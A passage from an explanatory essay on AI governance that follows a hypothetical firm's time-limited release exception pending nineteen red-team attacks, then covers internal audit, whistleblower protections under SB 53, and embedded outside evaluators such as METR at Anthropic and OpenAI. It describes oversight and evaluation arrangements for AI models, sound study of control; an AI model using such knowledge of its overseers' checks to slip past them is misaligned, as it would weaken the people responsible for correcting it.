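| Disagreement | One of five reviewers thinks an attacker could continue the same plan in a new conversation |
| Owner | Ruth Hallam, head of product, who can switch the model off |
| Second signature | Piet Vos, head of security, whom only the board can dismiss |
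| Risk accepted by | The chief executive, on Friday 26 February |
| Early end | Access closes the same day if any of the nineteen attacks succeeds |
| Expiry | 9 a.m. on Monday 15 March, when access closes automatically |
| Extension | Once, for up to seven days, by the board's safety committee only |
| Earlier exceptions to this rule | One in the past 12 months. A third triggers a review. |

By Friday 12 March the biologists have finished sixteen of the nineteen tests, and every attack has failed. Hallam asks for an extension, but the board's committee can't meet until Tuesday. At 9 a.m. on Monday the customers lose access, as Tarn had warned they might. The biologists finish on Wednesday, the last three attacks fail, and the chief executive can consider a full release under the ordinary rule. Hallam closes the record with a note of what the late tests found.

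If Tarn can't interrupt a trial for two days, the permission was never really temporary, even if closing access over three tests that will probably go well seems pedantic. The thousand customers would have become a reason to keep going, and the next team would have learned that it could ignore the date on the form.

Suppose instead that one of the nineteen attacks succeeds. Access closes that day. Even if the other eighteen fail, Tarn has seen one success in sixty attempts and can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 8 per cent. After the first forty-one attacks failed, it could claim 7 per cent. The extra tests have therefore weakened the case for release, and Tarn needs better safeguards before it tries again.

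### Auditors and staff who object

Someone still has to check that the record is accurate. Many companies follow the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. In this model, managers who make and sell a product also manage its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. At Tarn, Hallam would own the exception, Vos would challenge it, and an auditor would later check whether the model ended conversations after ten messages.

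Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that developers trying to build very general AI need an internal audit team that is independent of senior management. He thought the team could find weak risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He conceded that there isn't much empirical evidence for these benefits, and that they depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find problems.

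An auditor can check a random sample of launches instead of every one. If Tarn made 100 launches and ten of them broke a rule without a recorded exception, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor also needs to be able to reach the board without going through the executives. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, began to uncover a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, and she went to the head of the board's audit committee.

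Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an outside review about once a year. The outside reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish their findings.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board gets an update every quarter, including on reports that proved unfounded. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. It promises that its contracts won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

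California's SB 53 turned some of this into law in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to a manager, the state's attorney general or the federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. A product engineer who notices Tarn's missing tests may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law could still help if the launch is illegal.

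Legal protection is harder to use when a company gives another reason for a dismissal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would make a reporting channel less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

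### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has gone further so far. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

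Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it might expand those rights later.

Transluce, one of the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is running a six-week pilot from early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so at least some directors will see findings that the public can't.

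Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six people from another assessor will work at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts these assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that this kind of work has no established standards yet. But an employee who wants to report a hidden exception is unlikely to go through the company. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

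Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside large banks. These inspectors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

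### What outside reviews have found

The evidence on outside reviews of finished reports is better, because METR has published several. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but expected Anthropic to revise the report. Anthropic's own reviewers could have found the missing answer but apparently didn't.

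The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found a disagreement that matters more for an approver. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

The table shows what existed in early December 2026.

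| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Anonymous staff reports at Anthropic | In its policy now |
| Protection for safety staff under SB 53 | Law since January 2026 |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Access began in October |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Several completed, compulsory only in some cases |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Agreements signed for limited pilots |
| Employee-like access at OpenAI | Pledged in September, not yet given |
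| Government-licensed auditors | Proposed by Amodei in November |
| A published count of exceptions | Promised by neither company |

Deutscher reports that Amodei's proposal would legally require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts building a new model or tries to deploy one internally, and that a federal agency or licensed auditor would check it. This would involve outsiders earlier than most current arrangements do.

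### Delay, blame and dependence

Some of these procedures will slow executives down, and Schuett accepts that auditors add friction. But Tarn's rule was to wait for sixty tests, so the exception let it launch two weeks earlier. A company can also save time by deciding in advance which exceptions it will tolerate, as airlines do. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, since waiting for a test could leave customers exposed to an attack. Tarn could let one executive approve such a fix for 48 hours and have the second person review it afterwards.

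A form with several signatures can also help people avoid blame. Each person can claim to have filled in only one part, and the chief executive can claim to have relied on the others. Tarn can reduce this problem by giving each signature a different meaning. The head of testing confirms that the results are accurate, Vos states whether he agrees with the release, and only the chief executive accepts the risk. The head of testing then has to explain any false results, and the chief executive has to explain a poor judgement based on accurate ones.

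Making reviewers independent of the people they review is harder. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own condition, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Deciding how much shared business counts as dependence requires judgement.

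METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It still needs a company's permission to do the work, and a company can decline to invite it back. Transluce's plan to publish refused requests makes this pressure more visible, and a legal right of access would remove more of it. Inside a company, the board can reduce similar pressure on the second signatory by appointing that person and setting their pay.

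Secrecy makes all these arrangements hard for outsiders to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. That concern is reasonable, but McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve its Risk Reports, so outsiders have to take an approver's word that the missing evidence needed to stay secret.

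The same argument hardly applies to a count of exceptions. If Tarn reported that it granted seven last year, extended two and closed one early, a rival or an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. Publishing the count might tempt managers to record fewer exceptions, so an outside auditor would need to compare a random sample of launches with the register and publish how many unrecorded exceptions it found.
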